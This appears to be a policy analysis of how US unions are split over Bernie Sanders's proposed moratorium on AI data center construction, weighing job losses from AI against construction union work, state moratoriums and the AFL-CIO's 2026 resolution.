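Four days after the rally, Sanders opened a press conference on Capitol Hill by calling for the moratorium. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) lists six union leaders who spoke alongside him: Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, Randi Weingarten of the AFT, Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers, Becky Pringle of the National Education Association, Jamie Brown of National Nurses United, and Nelson.

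They agreed that AI needed rules but had different concerns. Shuler wanted "guardrails or protections" for workers. Shapero reports that Fain compared AI to NAFTA, which he said had come with "false promises of shared prosperity". According to Axios, he also mentioned his campaign for a 32-hour week. Pringle rejected Melania Trump's suggestion that a humanoid robot might one day teach children. Brown said that hospital executives were using untested AI to justify unsafe staffing and to replace nurses' clinical judgment.

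Nelson took the strongest position, saying that "we're not going to take one step forward until regulation is in place". Her case for Union Now is separate and does not involve AI.

Weingarten asked why unions should handle AI "contract by contract, when this is a national seismic issue". Her argument is strong because so few workers have union contracts. In June the AFL-CIO set a goal of adding at least 2 million members by 2032, according to North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention*. Even if it succeeds, only about 11 percent of workers will belong to unions, assuming the workforce stays its present size. A law could also help graduates whom companies never hire and, like the 1938 overtime law, would bind competing companies equally.

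Contracts still have some advantages over laws. Politico's journalists could take their employer to an arbitrator, whereas workers who rely on a federal law may have to wait for an agency that an unsympathetic president has weakened. Congress is also unlikely to write rules as specific as the one in the dockworkers' contract that requires one operator per crane.

### Where each union stands

The AFL-CIO, the teachers' federation, the government employees' union AFSCME and Nelson's parent union, CWA, signed a joint statement, published by the Economic Policy Institute, asking Congress for a strong federal framework on AI. They have no common position on data centers. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (June 2026) gives the clearest account of the split. The table adds later statements, including AFSCME's *Data Centers* (2026), a resolution from its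 August convention.

| Union or federation | Position on halting construction | Source |
|---|---|---|
| National Nurses United | Endorsed the Sanders bill | Bloomberg Law |
| American Association of University Professors | Endorsed the Sanders bill | Bloomberg Law |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Nelson wants a slowdown; no formal endorsement as of June | Bloomberg Law |
| AFSCME | Its affiliates should consider supporting state and local halts | AFSCME |
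| American Federation of Teachers | Wants safeguards; did not call for a halt | Bloomberg Law |
| AFL-CIO | Wants guardrails without a halt | Truthout |
| Electrical workers (IBEW) and other building trades | Oppose a halt | Truthout |

Reports conflict on whether Nelson's union, the flight attendants, backed the bill. Truthout listed it among the backers in August. Bloomberg Law's account is more reliable for June, because it had interviewed Nelson and contrasted her union with the nurses, who had signed on to the bill. The flight attendants may have endorsed the bill after that, or Truthout may have treated Nelson's appearance with Sanders as an endorsement.

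Nelson told Bloomberg Law that "we got to slow down and have some regulation in place". She worries about employers using AI to monitor or displace workers. Her union has also found a way to limit what companies do with workers' data without a new law. In November 2026, it announced that it and a coalition of other groups had won privacy protections for former Spirit Airlines flight attendants in the airline's bankruptcy case, which apply to the sale of Spirit's data to Google, according to Aero Crew News' *AFA Wins Data Privacy Protections for Former Spirit Flight Attendants* (2026).

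Weingarten has been careful to distinguish her position from Sanders's. "We did not call for the moratorium," she told reporters in May, and said her union was deferring to the AFL-CIO. The professors' association, which did endorse the bill, is an affiliate of her union.

Some of Weingarten's critics think she is too close to the AI companies. In 2025 her union announced a training center for teachers funded with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Lois Weiner, a writer and teacher union activist, told Truthout that union leaders had made such decisions "without informed debate with union members". The money may have made Weingarten more cautious, but the funding alone isn't proof that it changed her position. Many unions that receive no such funding also defer to the federation.

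AFSCME's position reflects its membership of state and local government workers. The resolution opposes subsidies for data centers partly on the grounds that tax breaks cost those governments more than they bring in. Less revenue can mean fewer jobs for AFSCME's members. *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), a second AFSCME resolution, says that officials facing budget shortfalls use AI as an excuse to cut jobs and services.

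### What data centers are worth to construction unions

Private companies were spending $50 billion on data center construction in April 2026, according to Census Bureau figures cited by Bloomberg Law. That was more than governments were spending on transportation infrastructure, and 2.3 percent of all construction spending. The $50 billion must be an annual rate, because it implies total construction spending of about $2.2 trillion, which is roughly what the country spends in a year.

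A halt would therefore leave almost 98 percent of construction unaffected. But data centers need an unusual amount of electrical and cooling work, so electricians and pipefitters would bear much of the loss. IBEW, which has about 900,000 members, sent them a memo in May urging them to lobby Congress against any ban and support strong labor standards instead.

The 319,000 extra construction jobs that Goldman Sachs links to data centers also help the unions' case. At the bank's June estimate of 11,000 jobs lost a month in other industries, AI would take about 29 months to eliminate that many. But most of the construction jobs may not be union jobs. About 11 percent of construction workers belonged to a union in 2025, and at that rate union members would hold about 35,000 of the new jobs. The true number is probably higher because national unions have negotiated labor agreements on some of the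 largest projects, including an Oracle and OpenAI campus in Michigan (Fortune, 2026).

Faiz Shakir, Sanders's chief political adviser, argues that short-term union construction jobs are not worth "the decimation of many, many long-term jobs". A finished data center employs few people. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* cites a report in which the utility Indiana Michigan Power says data centers create 100 times fewer jobs than other industries for the same amount of power. The institute adds that the electricians who build data centers often travel around the country between projects.

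The travel matters much less to a union with members in many towns than to a town that expects local jobs. The short length of each project also matters little to construction workers, who always need another building to work on when one is finished. Todd Vachon, a labor researcher at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that without new projects these workers are "basically on unemployment" until their benefits run out. Shakir's argument is really that other workers will lose more than construction workers gain. Even if he is right, an electrician who gives up work on a data center can't be sure that doing so will save anyone else's job.

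### The AFL-CIO's resolution

The AFL-CIO tried to keep these unions united at its June 2026 convention in Minneapolis. Its main resolution on AI, part of *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026), combined both sides' demands. Delegates wanted union labor to build the data centers and technology companies to pay their share of energy and water costs. They also called for limits on surveillance and for employers to bargain over new technology and disclose when they use AI in hiring.

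The resolution passed easily. In it, the federation tells politicians they can stand with Big Tech's drive for profit or with working people, but "you can't do both", according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*. Delegates, however, also endorsed "responsible data center growth" as long as it used union labor.

Nelson said the resolution fell short. She wanted every union in one room to discuss how AI was affecting its members, and she told Bloomberg Law that labor should help design a human-centered technology from the ground up instead of reacting to it or asking for "labor provisions". Her criticism fits the clause on data centers, which mostly covers who builds them and who pays for the electricity. But she did not say in the interview what a better resolution would contain. If she meant a halt, the unions would probably have disagreed about it.

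Shuler calls the conflict between workers, communities and the environment "a false choice". That month she also told Punchbowl News, "we just don't think that a moratorium is the way to get there". Chrissy Lynch, who leads the federation in Massachusetts, was more positive about data centers, which she expects to serve hospitals and universities that need the computing power.

### What governments have done since July

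Governors have moved faster than Congress. In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York halted permits for new data centers until the state writes rules for the largest ones. It was the first statewide moratorium, according to *New York contractors decry state’s data center moratorium, the nation’s first* (Thibault, 2026). In early August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who had promoted data centers, stopped approving them. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania tightened his state's rules the same month, a year after celebrating a $20 billion Amazon investment.

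These measures mainly respond to complaints about electricity, water and local disruption. In the US Senate, opponents blocked a bill by Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, that would have made technology companies pay for the power plants and other infrastructure their data centers need. Trump had said he would sign it, which suggests that Congress may find it easier to agree on electricity costs than on jobs.

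Unions have focused on narrower laws about AI at work. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that the AFL-CIO is asking state legislatures to limit AI surveillance of workers and to stop AI from making health care decisions without human oversight. The AFL-CIO also welcomed a California law setting guardrails on AI.

The Teamsters want a law requiring a human "safety operator" in every robotaxi and driverless truck. The law would directly preserve jobs that AI threatens, much as federal safety rules preserve flight attendants' jobs. Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, told Bomey that the whole point of robotaxis is to get rid of the driver. Chris Urmson, who runs the driverless-truck company Aurora, replies that trucking is dangerous and bad for drivers' health. If driverless trucks prove safer, the union will find it harder to defend the rule on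 safety grounds and will have to argue openly that the jobs are worth protecting.

### The case for a halt

Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) presents a moratorium as a way to force democratic control over AI. An AI company with customers waiting loses money every month it can't build, which would give it a reason to accept laws it would otherwise oppose. The pressure would work much like a strike, but automation would not weaken it, because a ban on construction would hurt an AI company however few people it employed.

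A halt could also slow displacement directly. If demand for AI kept growing but the number of data centers did not, computing would become more expensive, and employers would automate fewer jobs. But the effect might be small. Suppose a customer service worker costs $30 an hour and AI can do the same work for $5. The price of AI would have to rise sixfold before replacing the worker stopped saving the employer money. Engineers would also keep finding ways to do more with existing computers.

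Stephen Lerner, who helped lead the Justice for Janitors organizing campaign, thinks a halt would also help unions grow. In Portside's *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), he argues that unions grow when they are part of a larger movement, and that the revolt against data centers is one of the broadest in recent history. More than 100 communities had adopted moratoriums by March. Unions that side with the companies could lose the sympathy of people who might otherwise join or support them.

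The weakest part of the case is the assumption that this pressure would win protections for workers. Many people who oppose a data center are worried about their electric bill, their water or the noise. In an Ohio poll, 67 percent of people had an unfavorable opinion of data centers and 18 percent a favorable one, but favorable opinions outnumbered unfavorable ones when pollsters added pledges to keep electricity cheap, create jobs and generate tax revenue. An industry-backed group paid for the poll, and a pledge in a survey is easier to believe than one from a developer. Still, cheaper electricity would probably satisfy many of the movement's supporters, and the halt could end before workers got anything. Matt Hasan, an economist, told Newsweek that a coalition demanding accountability is not the same as one ready to stop construction nationally.

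### The case for building with union labor and safeguards

Supporters of construction point to the jobs it already provides. Building data centers pays electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers well, and unions can use the work to train apprentices who will later build other things. Hasan agrees that AI companies should not pass their infrastructure costs on to ordinary customers, but he calls a national moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response". Making developers pay for the power they use would protect customers from those costs without putting anyone out of work.

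Construction unions also have leverage over AI companies. A company in a hurry needs their skills, as well as political help in towns where its project is unpopular. Union members can speak for the project at council meetings as local workers. Mike Monroe, chief of staff at their federation, North America's Building Trades Unions, told Bloomberg Law that "it's helpful to have us in the room".

Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests that these unions could use this position to make demands about safety, job protection and profit sharing. They would be like the last 50 workers in the strike example, without whom nothing runs. An agreement on these demands could protect people far beyond construction without action by Congress.

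The construction unions seem unlikely to bargain for other workers. In September 2026 IBEW and four other unions joined OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, and the data center operator QTS in the American Infrastructure Alliance. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) describes the alliance's plan to campaign in seven states for responsible growth and against moratoriums. Its proposed standards are for the data centers, and none of its announced aims would limit what employers do with the AI that runs in them. Unions have opposed some safeguards as well as bans. Fortune reports that in Illinois they worked against proposed standards that would have required data centers to supply their own energy.

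Lerner doubts that the boom will even strengthen the construction unions. He writes that 80 percent of American construction workers belonged to a union at the end of the Second World War. The industry has since added almost 7 million jobs, while its union membership has stayed at around 1 million. He blames part of the decline in the unionized share on unions moving their members to the best-paid large projects and leaving other work to nonunion companies. He says this happened in the 1970s and 1980s, when much of the region's unionized workforce went to build the Washington Metro.

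His history is a good warning against relying on one kind of project, but it doesn't show that turning down the Metro would have kept the rest of the industry unionized. Unions could instead take the data center work and spend part of the extra dues on organizing smaller building sites. If they also want to win protections for workers in other industries, they will have to press AI companies during construction, because a finished data center needs very few electricians.
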